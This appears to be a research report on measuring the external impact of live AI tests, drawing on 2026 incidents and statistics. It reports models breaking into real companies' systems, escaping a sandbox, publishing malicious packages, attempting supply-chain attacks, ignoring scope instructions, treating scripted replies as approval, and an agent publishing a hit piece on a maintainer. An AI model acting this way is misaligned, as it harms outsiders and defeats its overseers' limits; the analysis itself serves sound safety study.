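One company seems to have been attacked repeatedly. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the fictional name in one exercise matched a real web domain, and that models from several of its customers attacked that domain. When Opus 4.7 broke into a system it had targeted by mistake, it found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI systems had left there. Each developer could truthfully describe its own part as a rare accident in a very large number of runs, but the company had to deal with all of these accidents, which a review that looks at one test at a time would miss.

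Irregular says that the company's domain also lacked several common security practices, so most of the leading models would have found it easy to break into. This is a reason not to infer too much about the models' skill. It also suggests that when an agent searches the internet for a way in, the harm will tend to fall on organisations with weak defences, which may be less able to notice it or recover.

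#### Checks before the test

Irregular did run one check that protects outsiders. Its staff normally make sure that a fictional company doesn't share a name with a real company or website, but in this case the real domain was obscure and they missed it. Irregular points out that such a check can also go out of date, because people constantly register new domains. Its teams usually have 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which involves thousands of simulations or more, so they have little time to repeat checks.

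The name would have mattered much less if the agents had really been offline. Anthropic says either company could have tested every route to the internet before the evaluations began, monitored the logs in real time, or reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. In this report's terms, Irregular checked whether the plan named an outsider, but nobody checked the system's reach.

Irregular says it gave the models the target's name and the internal addresses where they should find it. Anthropic says none of its prompts told Claude which systems were in scope or limited where it could search. Both accounts can be true, because giving a model the target's address doesn't restrict it to that address.

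#### Who noticed, and when

When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in late July, the two it reached had not detected anything. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August. Google's case dates from May, but Irregular didn't tell the developers about the problem until late July (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026).

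Part of the reason is that hacking tests are hard to monitor. The models are supposed to attack, so the logs are full of attacks, and the few that hit real systems usually came hundreds of steps into a run. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Another likely reason is that the organisers thought the tests were isolated. AISI knew its agents were online, and it noticed its incident after three days. These are only a handful of cases, and AISI was partly lucky, but a team that believes its agents can't reach real systems has little reason to check whether they have.

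Some early accounts were too mild. In July, Anthropic described the Opus 4.7 incident as access to a database with several hundred rows. By September, it was reporting that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic also at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and said that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Even a developer with complete transcripts can underestimate a test's effects after the event, so organisers' forecasts deserve some caution.

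Irregular's account also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's. Irregular says the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one. The difference affects what needs fixing, since one unlucky name is a much smaller problem than an environment that was open to the internet in several exercises.

The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google didn't think the hacks required public disclosure. According to ETV Bharat, Google reasoned that its safety checks had worked as intended because the model stopped before doing further damage. But the model had already entered three companies' systems without permission, which is an external impact even if nothing else followed.

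Whether a model stops can also depend partly on luck. Anthropic's internal research model broke off its attack when it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within the next ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in the other replays, but the mild outcome of the original run is weak evidence of how a repeat of the test would end.

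#### When isolation itself fails

The July attack on Hugging Face had a different cause. According to Anthropic's summary, OpenAI had put its models in an isolated test environment, and they broke out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then reached Hugging Face's production systems. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) adds that the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, also got into customer environments on other AI infrastructure services, and that OpenAI found more affected organisations than it had first reported. The expected impact was again zero, but the attack affected Hugging Face, other companies and their customers. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) describes bringing in outside advisers after the attack to establish what the models had done to third parties. Testing the connection beforehand,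 which would probably have caught the problem at Irregular, would not have caught a flaw that nobody knew about.

### Small public trials of ordinary agents

The hacking tests combined dangerous tasks with reduced safeguards. Most live tests are much less dangerous and have so far had smaller effects on outsiders. The three trials below had no hacking task, and none is known to have had an independent safety or ethics review first.

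The AI Village agents had been emailing strangers for some time before one of them wrote to Rob Pike. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a November 2025 blog post by the project, described how its Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so many messages never reached anyone.

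The organisers expected little harm, and for a typical recipient they were probably right, since deleting an unwanted email takes a few seconds. The harm was spread thinly over many people, though a few, like Pike, were seriously annoyed. But the number of recipients stayed down in November mainly because the agents were bad at finding addresses. By Christmas, one of them could find Pike's real address. The trial's footprint had hardly changed, but its external impact depended on a skill that was improving.

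A second case involved a volunteer who had never heard of the trial. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language. In February 2026, he rejected an AI agent's code change because the project wanted a human contributor to be responsible for such changes. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh tells the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

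An anonymous person claiming to be the agent's operator later contacted Shambaugh. They described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and said they had supervised it very little. If that is true, the expected impact was some useful code and perhaps a little extra work for maintainers. Instead, the agent attacked Shambaugh's reputation, and he had to respond in public.

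It's uncertain how far the agent acted by itself, since an anonymous operator could have prompted the post and denied it. This made little difference to Shambaugh, who had not joined a test, didn't know who was running it, and had nobody to complain to while it was going on. A rule about exemptions would also do little for people in his position, because someone who runs an agent anonymously from home is very unlikely to apply for an exemption or a review.

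Project Vend shows that a live test can go badly without hurting many outsiders. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's own account, the model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. The shop began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

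Anthropic and Andon Labs expected to learn whether a model could run a business, and they paid for most of its mistakes. The customers were mainly Anthropic's own staff. More importantly, the email tool couldn't send real emails, so the model's messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the supplier without telling the model. The model once became confused about a conversation it had never had and threatened to find another supplier. With a working email account, it could have sent that kind of message to real businesses.

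This is the best case here for the view that some live tests don't need much review, but it is a fairly specific one. The impact on outsiders stayed low because the organisers had limited what the agent could reach, and it would have done so even if they had been wrong about how the model would behave. The AI Village, by contrast, gave its agents real email, which let them contact outsiders.

### Why these cases can't show how common harm is

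The cases above are not a representative sample of live tests. Thousands of uneventful trials leave no incident report, which makes live tests look more dangerous than they are. Unnoticed harm is also missing from the record, which makes them look safer. Disclosure also depends on chance. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's announcement, and Google's case became public through a newspaper. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern, but said they showed the risk was no longer hypothetical.

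The Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google incidents all trace back to Irregular's test environments, so they are closer to one failure that affected four developers than to four separate failures. They also all came from hacking tests. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its commercial models would have blocked what its models did in the incidents it reported in July. A company testing a booking assistant on 200 customers could reasonably say that these incidents don't apply to it, and the AI Village would be a more useful comparison.

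The models entered the systems of real companies, which counts against the suspicion that the disclosures exaggerate the danger. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that commentators asked whether the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the models were. Anthropic and OpenAI do benefit from a reputation for building powerful systems, but Google kept quiet about its case, so publicity is an unlikely motive there.

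The nearest thing to a systematic count is Anthropic's second search, which covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations and training unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. A Claude model then reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring about Anthropic's own tests, although the company used its own model to look for its models' misconduct. The search was also limited to incidents as serious as a break-in, so it provides little evidence of how many people received unwanted emails.

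## How can a claim of negligible impact be measured?

An organiser who says a test will have negligible impact might mean that it will affect very few outsiders, that it will hardly harm those it affects, or that it probably won't affect anybody. A test can meet one of these standards and fail another badly, so the claim means little until the organiser says which standard applies.

### Possible criteria

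The most obvious measure, the number of outsiders affected, would rank some real cases in the wrong order. The AI Village agents sent about 300 emails to charities and journalists, and a typical recipient lost a few seconds at most. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh's character affected one person, who was probably much worse off.

Severity, which *AI Harmonics* (2025) defines as the magnitude or intensity of negative impacts, is a better measure for Shambaugh's case. But a severity scale designed for disasters is too coarse for most live tests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a five-level scale on which a privacy breach reaches level four only if it affects more than a million people. An agent that wasted somebody's afternoon and one that downloaded a small company's user data would probably both rank near the bottom of that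 scale.

Doing arithmetic with severity ratings is also risky. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses almost 1,500 incidents, rated in MIT's data from 0 to 5 on several kinds of harm. It treats the ratings as ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) instead gives each severity level a numerical weight, in a study of self-driving vehicles. Since 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor, the weights did little to separate them. Even so, the weighted total seemed to be rising while the number of incidents had levelled off. The evidence for that rise was weak (p = 0.078), but the example illustrates how a simple count could miss a shift towards worse incidents.

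The probability of failure is a natural measure for tests that usually go well, but it leaves out how much harm a failure causes. Fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's hacking exercises went wrong, yet those that did ended in break-ins at real companies.

Reversibility seems to be a useful but imperfect measure of impact. People worry less about effects they can undo, but a strict rule would forbid an agent from emailing a restaurant to ask about its opening hours, because nobody can unsend an email. A looser rule might allow an agent to publish a software package because the package can be taken down, even though it can do lasting harm before then. The public software registry took down Mythos 5's malicious package within about an hour, but by then the agent had a security company's credentials.

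A test's duration is easy to cap but is a poor guide to harm. Project Vend ran for about a month with almost no effect on outsiders, whereas the malicious package reached 15 systems in the hour it was online. An account or file that an agent leaves behind can also cause trouble after the time limit ends the test.

Consent can't be a general condition for exemption, because organisers often don't know in advance who the outsiders will be. Requiring it would rule out almost every live test, including the call to the restaurant. But consent still matters, because the deception in the Reddit experiment was objectionable even if no user lost anything by it.

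Detectability is whether anyone would notice harm, preferably in time to limit it. If organisers treat a lack of complaints as a sign of low impact, they will give more weight to a conspicuous mistake than to an unnoticed theft. Rob Pike complained publicly about a letter, while the two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed that a model had broken into their systems. Even good detection doesn't make a test harmless. In Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that detection after an incident will not be enough by itself.

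Finally, effects can accumulate over many tests, as they did for the company that several developers' models attacked during Irregular's exercises. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites a precedent in the EU's rules on digital failures at financial firms, which add together related incidents with the same root cause. A similar rule for AI tests would have covered the attacks on that company. However, it would require someone who can see everyone's tests, and it could be unfair to an organiser whose agent sends a charity one polite email after nine other organisers' agents have done the same.

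### Why a cap on footprint does not cap reach

The easiest promises to make about a test are limits on its size and duration, such as 20 users, 50 runs or two weeks. These limits control how many chances the system gets to act, but not how much it can do with each chance.

A single run can affect many external systems. When Anthropic's internal research model couldn't reach its intended target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post about AISI's technical report, describes a single run in which Mythos 5 created 145 repositories (project folders) and 33 software releases on GitHub. Malicious package data from these repositories ran in at least 53 isolated environments belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating software automatically. GitHub designed those environments to handle untrusted code, so this was not a break-in,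 but a one-run limit would not have prevented it.

An agent can have a large effect partly because other people's computers install or distribute what it publishes. Mythos 5 published one package, and 15 systems installed it. According to Anthropic, the model was unaware of the security company it affected most. A post to a mailing list could spread similarly. Agents can also help one another, and Chaos Labs reports that some of AISI's agents used a shared repository as a message board.

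Halving the number of runs should halve the expected number of bad ones, but each bad run would be as dangerous as before. To limit how far a bad run's effects can spread, organisers have to restrict what the model can access, as Project Vend's organisers did when they gave the model an email tool that couldn't send real email. They also have to check that the restriction works, because a test meant to have no outside effects, like Irregular's exercises, can still have them.

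### Expected harm and rare disasters

Expected harm combines several of these criteria in one estimate:

expected harm = number of runs × chance of harm per run × average harm when it happens

A small test can still have a large expected harm because footprint mostly affects the first term, while reach mostly affects the last term.

Suppose a company plans 1,000 runs of an agent that can send email and edit software (the figures are invented). In 5% of the runs, the agent wastes an outsider's time, costing $20 per run. The expected harm from these nuisances is 1,000 × 0.05 × $20, or $1,000. Each run also has a 1 in 100,000 chance that the agent corrupts a widely used program and causes a $10 million loss. This adds 1,000 × 0.00001 × $10 million, or $100,000, to the expected harm.

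The rare loss accounts for 99% of the expected harm but has only a 1% chance of happening during the 1,000 runs. The company would most likely finish with about 50 minor complaints and sincerely conclude that the test had cost outsiders $1,000. It would have learned almost nothing about the rare loss.

The formula also requires a common unit. Money is an acceptable unit for wasted time and broken software but a much worse one for a damaged reputation, and ordinal severity ratings don't work at all. The total doesn't show how losses are distributed, so a loss of $1 million to one volunteer counts the same as a loss of $1 to each of a million people.

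### The chance of at least one event

If an event has probability p in a single run, the run avoids it with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent of one another, n of them all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one event is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each run has a 1% chance of an event, the chance of at least one event in 122 runs is 1 − 0.99^122, or about 71%.

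The result is the same if 122 organisers each do a single run. Each could truthfully say its test was 99% likely to go well, and if reviewers considered each test separately, all 122 would be exempt. Much smaller risks also add up in large programmes. If the risk were 1 in 100,000 per run, a developer that carried out 141,006 runs, the number in Anthropic's first search, would have about a 76% chance of at least one event.

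### What a clean pilot can rule out

An organiser may point to a pilot in which nothing went wrong. To see how much this proves, find the event rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate because, if the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no events in n trials would be less than 5%.

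For 30 clean runs, the shortcut gives 10% and the exact calculation gives 9.5%. The pilot therefore can't rule out a rate of 9%, or about one bad run in 11. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. The company would need about 300,000 clean runs to rule out the $10 million accident in the example above at the same confidence.

The calculation assumes that the organisers know which failures to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures that nobody has seen yet. It adapts a classic statistical method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist encounters will belong to a new species. Each kind of failure counts as a species, and testing continues until the chance of finding a new kind falls below a chosen limit.

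Their bound remains valid even if testers check it after every run and stop as soon as they like the answer. Ordinary bounds can mislead when testers do this, as they often will in practice. The method also gave tighter bounds than simpler alternatives on records of coding agents doing real work. It is probably closer to what a reviewer needs than the 3/n rule, because it bounds the chance of a new kind of failure, and organisers tend to have plans for the failures they thought of. But it does not cover how much damage a new kind of failure would do. The test tasks also have to be representative of real use, or differ from it in ways the testers can correct for. Li and colleagues note that without any data or assumptions, the only safe upper bound on the chance of an unseen failure is 100%.

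Some serious harms take several steps, and how much a clean test record shows about them depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four milestones. An evaluator tests the agent ten times at each milestone, and the agent never succeeds. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record is enough to certify, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts, where each try at a milestone counts as an attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the same bound for only 10 attempts.

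The gap is large because progress compounds. When success at each of the four steps is rare, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the chance of completing all four if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but multiplies that chance by about 16 if the agent keeps its progress. Agents on the open internet often do keep their progress, since an account registered today will usually still exist tomorrow, and AISI's agents inherited accounts from each other.

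### Rates from the published counts

AISI published enough detail to calculate some rates. GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions happened in one run, so the other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's. The Wilson intervals below give the range of true rates that fit the counts reasonably well.

| System under test | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
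| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The overall rate of 8.2% would poorly predict the result of testing any single model. On these figures, ten independent runs of Mythos 5 would have about a 90% chance of at least one unsanctioned action, compared with about 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but this is limited evidence because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have about a 12% chance of completing nine runs without an unsanctioned action.

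Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2 in 100,000. Counting the six affected runs instead gives about 4 in 100,000, and the search missed a seventh affected run.

The total number of runs is even more open to argument than the number of incidents. Claude could have obtained internet access in all 141,006 runs but may not have had it in every one, so the rate among connected runs may have been much higher. Anthropic's later search found the same seven runs among 481 million transcripts, or about 1.5 in 100 million. Among the 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, the rate was a little under one in a million. An organiser who wanted a reassuring figure could choose the largest total. The relevant total is the number of runs with similar access and a similar task to the planned test, which will often be small.

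How often a model acts harmfully can depend heavily on the situation. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 exercise in a simulation, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The very low rates above are consistent with this, because most of the runs Anthropic searched presumably never put a model in that position.

### Why past runs may not predict the next ones

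The formulas for repeated runs assume independence, but AISI's agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. If AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol alone, the model would have found no exposed token, and its only bad run might have been uneventful. The intervals in the table are therefore probably too narrow.

A shared fault can greatly change the chance that at least one run goes wrong. If there is a 1% chance that somebody leaves a test's internet connection open by mistake, and every run then goes wrong, each run still has a 1% chance of going wrong and the expected number of bad runs in 122 is still about 1.2. But the chance of at least one bad run is 1%, instead of the 71% it would be if the runs failed independently. Similarly, 30 clean runs on one correctly configured machine provide only about one piece of evidence on whether the organiser will configure the next machine correctly.

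Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a version of this problem in multi-step tasks. If one hidden condition determines whether every step succeeds, and it holds 1% of the time, an agent completes a two-step task 1% of the time. Treating the steps as independent would give 0.01%, which is 100 times too low.

A record also applies only to the system that was tested. In Anthropic's replication, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took the harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models acted only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. The newer models did better in this case, but AISI had relied on its experience with older models and was unpleasantly surprised. Changing the prompt can also change the result. When Anthropic replayed parts of the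 Opus 4.7 attack with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

### No harm, no known harm and near misses

AISI's technical report, as Willison quotes it, concludes that "to the best of our knowledge, no real-world harm resulted". This is weaker than a finding that no harm occurred, and how much weaker depends on how thoroughly someone looked. Chaos Labs reports that AISI reviewed all 212,840 messages in the 122 runs, using automated screening followed by manual analysis. That review is much better evidence than an absence of complaints, but a transcript records what an agent did and can easily miss later effects on someone else's computer.

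People also disagree about what counts as impact. The AI Incident Database's entry on the AISI test, *Incident 1633*, lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as allegedly harmed, but also notes that no resulting harm was identified. These statements are compatible because the database covers both harm and "near harm", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The same paper finds that recent regulation tends to use narrower categories based on harm.

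The AISI incident was a near miss for users of the targeted software, but it is hard to tell how close it came to harming them. Chaos Labs says earlier versions of the malicious code could have compromised users if a maintainer had merged it and someone had run it, but that the final version depended on an address inside the simulated network and wouldn't have worked elsewhere.

Near misses are useful for measurement because they are more common than disasters. If AISI had counted only known harm from successful attacks, all 122 runs would have been clean, and the 3/n rule would have given an upper bound of about 2.5%. Counting unsanctioned actions gives a rate of 8.2% for the same runs. Both figures are correct, but an organiser who reported only the first would give reviewers a poor idea of how the agents behaved. Other industries already use this kind of evidence. *Designing escalation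 criteria for international AI incident response* cites banking rules that include near misses in risk management and aviation rules that require investigators to examine them without assigning blame.

### What organisers can check before a test

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) score the consequences of a failure before running the agent and learn its likelihood from the runs. They scored 70 simulated airline-service tasks. Tasks that required an irreversible action got 5, those that required other changes to records got 3 or 4, and those that required only looking up information got 1.

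They then replayed 824 recorded trials to compare ways of choosing which tasks to run. With 50 trials, their best method found 86% of the failures, weighted by impact, that an evaluator with perfect foresight could have found, while spreading the trials evenly found 25%. Organisers can therefore learn a good deal about serious failures from a small pilot if they concentrate on the tasks where failure would matter most.

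The scores are based on the actions a task is supposed to require, so they don't measure what else the agent could do in a live test. They also give reading the lowest score, although an agent that reads a stranger's private messages has already done some harm.

The same division between before and after applies to the other criteria:

| Criterion | What organisers can check before a test | What they can learn only afterwards |
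|---|---|---|
| Number of outsiders | Which people and systems the agent could reach | How many it affected |
| Severity | The worst plausible result of the access it has | What outsiders actually lost |
| Probability | A range, if they have runs of the same system on similar tasks | How often this test went wrong |
| Reversibility | Which available actions nobody can undo | Whether anyone managed to undo the rest |
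| Duration | When the runs stop and the accounts close | How long the effects lasted |
| Consent | Who has agreed to take part | Whom else the agent involved |
| Detectability | Whether the monitoring catches a planted event | Some of what it missed |
| Accumulation | Which other known tests share the same set-up or targets | The combined burden on any one outsider |

Most checks organisers can do in advance are of what the system can access. A reviewer can ask for proof that a machine has no internet connection, or try to send an email from the agent's account and see whether it arrives. But the claim that outsiders will hardly notice the test is a prediction, and there may be very little evidence for it before the first run.

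## When is the system under test itself the hazard?

A test plan describes what the organisers will do, who will take part and when the test will stop. Whether that is enough to judge the risk depends on what they are testing.

Suppose a hospital tests a new thermometer on 50 patients. The danger lies in the procedure rather than the thermometer itself, because nurses might trust a bad reading or use the device on the wrong people. A careful reviewer can find these risks in the plan. If the plan is safe, it will probably stay safe when the manufacturer supplies a slightly better thermometer, so an exemption could be based on the procedure alone.

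Suppose a hospital gives an agent a browser, an email account and the job of reducing missed appointments. The agent might try methods that its operators did not plan, such as writing to patients' employers. The test plan covers only what the operators expect, and the same agent would bring this risk to any test with similar access. An exemption based on the plan would depend on a forecast of the agent's behaviour, and it could become unsafe even if the plan stayed the same.

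In real tests, the problem can be part of the plan or come from something the system does outside it. In the Reddit experiment, the AI accounts argued with users as the experimenters intended, so the problem was visible in the plan. The plan for the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenge involved only simulated networks, but one model caused a problem by how it used its internet connection.

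### What biologists exempt

Biologists have long had to decide which experiments with altered organisms need review. In the United States, the main rules are the *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, which the National Institutes of Health first issued in 1976. Institutions that receive NIH money for this kind of research must follow them. Non-exempt experiments go to the institution's biosafety committee, and the riskiest also need NIH approval. Researchers don't have to register exempt experiments with the committee, although other safety rules may apply.

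In the 2024 edition, most of the exemptions depend on what the genetic material is and where it can go. They cover:

- synthetic material that cannot replicate in a living cell, is not designed to integrate into DNA, and does not produce a toxin with a lethal dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight (the dose that kills half the animals in a test)
- material outside any organism, cell or virus, provided nobody has modified it to get through cell membranes
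- an exact copy of a sequence from a single natural source
- material that stays in the species it came from, or that combines DNA from species known to exchange it naturally
- genomes that have picked up a natural "jumping gene".

A final category covers experiments that the NIH director, after public notice and comment, finds pose no significant risk. These include most work with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a gut bacterium, and with certain yeasts and *Bacillus* species. They also include cell cultures containing less than half the genome of a virus that infects animals or plants, and some purchasing and breeding of genetically modified rodents.

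An experiment with K-12 loses its exemption if it uses DNA from organisms in Risk Groups 3 or 4 (which cause serious or lethal human disease), clones a gene for a toxin that harms vertebrates, or uses more than 10 litres of culture. A researcher who clones a botulinum toxin gene in K-12 needs approval from both the committee and the NIH, however small the experiment.

The order of these conditions is useful for AI. The volume limit applies to organisms that the NIH has already found to be low-risk, and a small volume doesn't make a dangerous organism exempt. By analogy, a limit of 20 users or 50 runs would make sense for a kind of AI system already shown to be harmless, but having few users or runs could not by itself exempt a dangerous system. The exceptions also still apply when the material is put into a safe host. Similarly, a familiar chatbot could lose its exemption when a company gives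 it an email account.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. K-12 is a well-studied organism whose relevant traits change slowly, and laboratories around the world use it. An AI model may be only a few weeks old, and two systems with the same name can behave differently because one has its safeguards switched off. Toxicologists can measure a lethal dose in nanograms, but there is no comparable unit for how readily an agent will deceive a stranger. Bacteria can escape and evolve, but an agent may also read a website's rules and look for a way around them.

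The NIH also recommends basic laboratory containment for exempt work with *E. coli* K-12. A live test can, by definition, affect outsiders, so the closer biological comparison may be a field trial, which has its own rules.

### AISI's outdated judgement

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for particular models in a particular setting. It wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could do with the models, and such an attacker would have internet access. AISI kept the same setting and judgement as the models improved.

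The original judgement may well have been right. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic replayed part of the incident from a fixed point with different models. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of its replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. A reviewer who had seen only the plan could not have distinguished the Mythos 5 test from the others.

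Hacking tests were also an exception at AISI, which says it already uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The agents with the most dangerous tasks therefore had some of the loosest network restrictions. AISI chose this deliberately to make the tests realistic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

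### Same test, different system

A more capable model can make a safe test hazardous. AISI later built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If a test plan was safe with Sol because Sol would fail, it would not be safe with either Astra model.

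The Zero Energy test also went wrong in a small way. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a router misconfiguration let the models fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had disabled internet access, so the models only reached more of the simulation. The same error in a connected test could have exposed real companies.

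*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes 100 simulated hacking challenges that AISI built to measure how often models would attack outsiders. Each model received a target, a list of the networks it could attack, and usually a summary of earlier failed attempts. Internet access appeared to be on by accident, but another AI model was generating the responses to everything the tested model did. The researchers counted how often the tested model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the challenge. This is called a supply-chain attack because the code would reach the project's users.

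GPT-6 Astra attempted supply chain attacks in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In a typical attack, Astra noticed that part of the target's software shared a name with a public project, studied the project's maintainer, wrote and tested malicious code, and tried to open an account under a false identity. Many runs ended there because the model couldn't solve the CAPTCHA, so the rates might have been higher with more time.

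In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, extended the comparison to eight models. The new figures for Astra and Sol were close to the earlier ones:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
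| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same clean record, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it saw practical obstacles to an attack. It might behave worse if attacking were easier or if it had a tool that removed those obstacles. An organiser who cites a clean record should therefore be able to say whether the system declined to cause harm or was unable to. The models' stated reasons are only a rough guide because they may be incomplete.

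AISI ran all these tests without the filters that normally block hacking. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's filters would probably have stopped much of what Astra did. The rates would therefore probably be a poor estimate for the product OpenAI sells.

The researchers added one sentence to the instructions for the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell surprisingly far, from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Any reviewer could ask for a sentence like this, and adding it takes little effort. But at a rate of 4 in 49, ten independent runs would still have about a 57% chance of at least one attack. That estimate applies only to these ten scenarios, with the filters off.

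Requiring the agent to ask for permission worked less well, because nobody was there to answer. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The same automatic message always told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes even after noting that the message was probably automatic. A plan could truthfully describe the agent as seeking approval before contacting outsiders, yet omit that a script gives the approval.

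By contrast, OpenAI writes in its safety overview for Astra that its alignment evaluations show the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct, because AISI looked at one kind of violation in difficult hacking tasks. It is hard to give a model a single hazard rating, because a model that is safer on average may be more dangerous in the test that somebody wants to exempt.

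### Whether the model treats its surroundings as real

During the July incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and said they were part of the exercise. If this was simply a mistake, organisers could have corrected it by telling the model who was real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether it was a mistake.

An agent working on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it direct questions.

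With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. The results depended on the exact question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and actions.

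Asking a model whether it understands the limits of a test is a poor check. Mythos 5 gave sensible answers and attacked anyway, so similar answers in an application for an exemption would be weak evidence that a model will stay within those limits.

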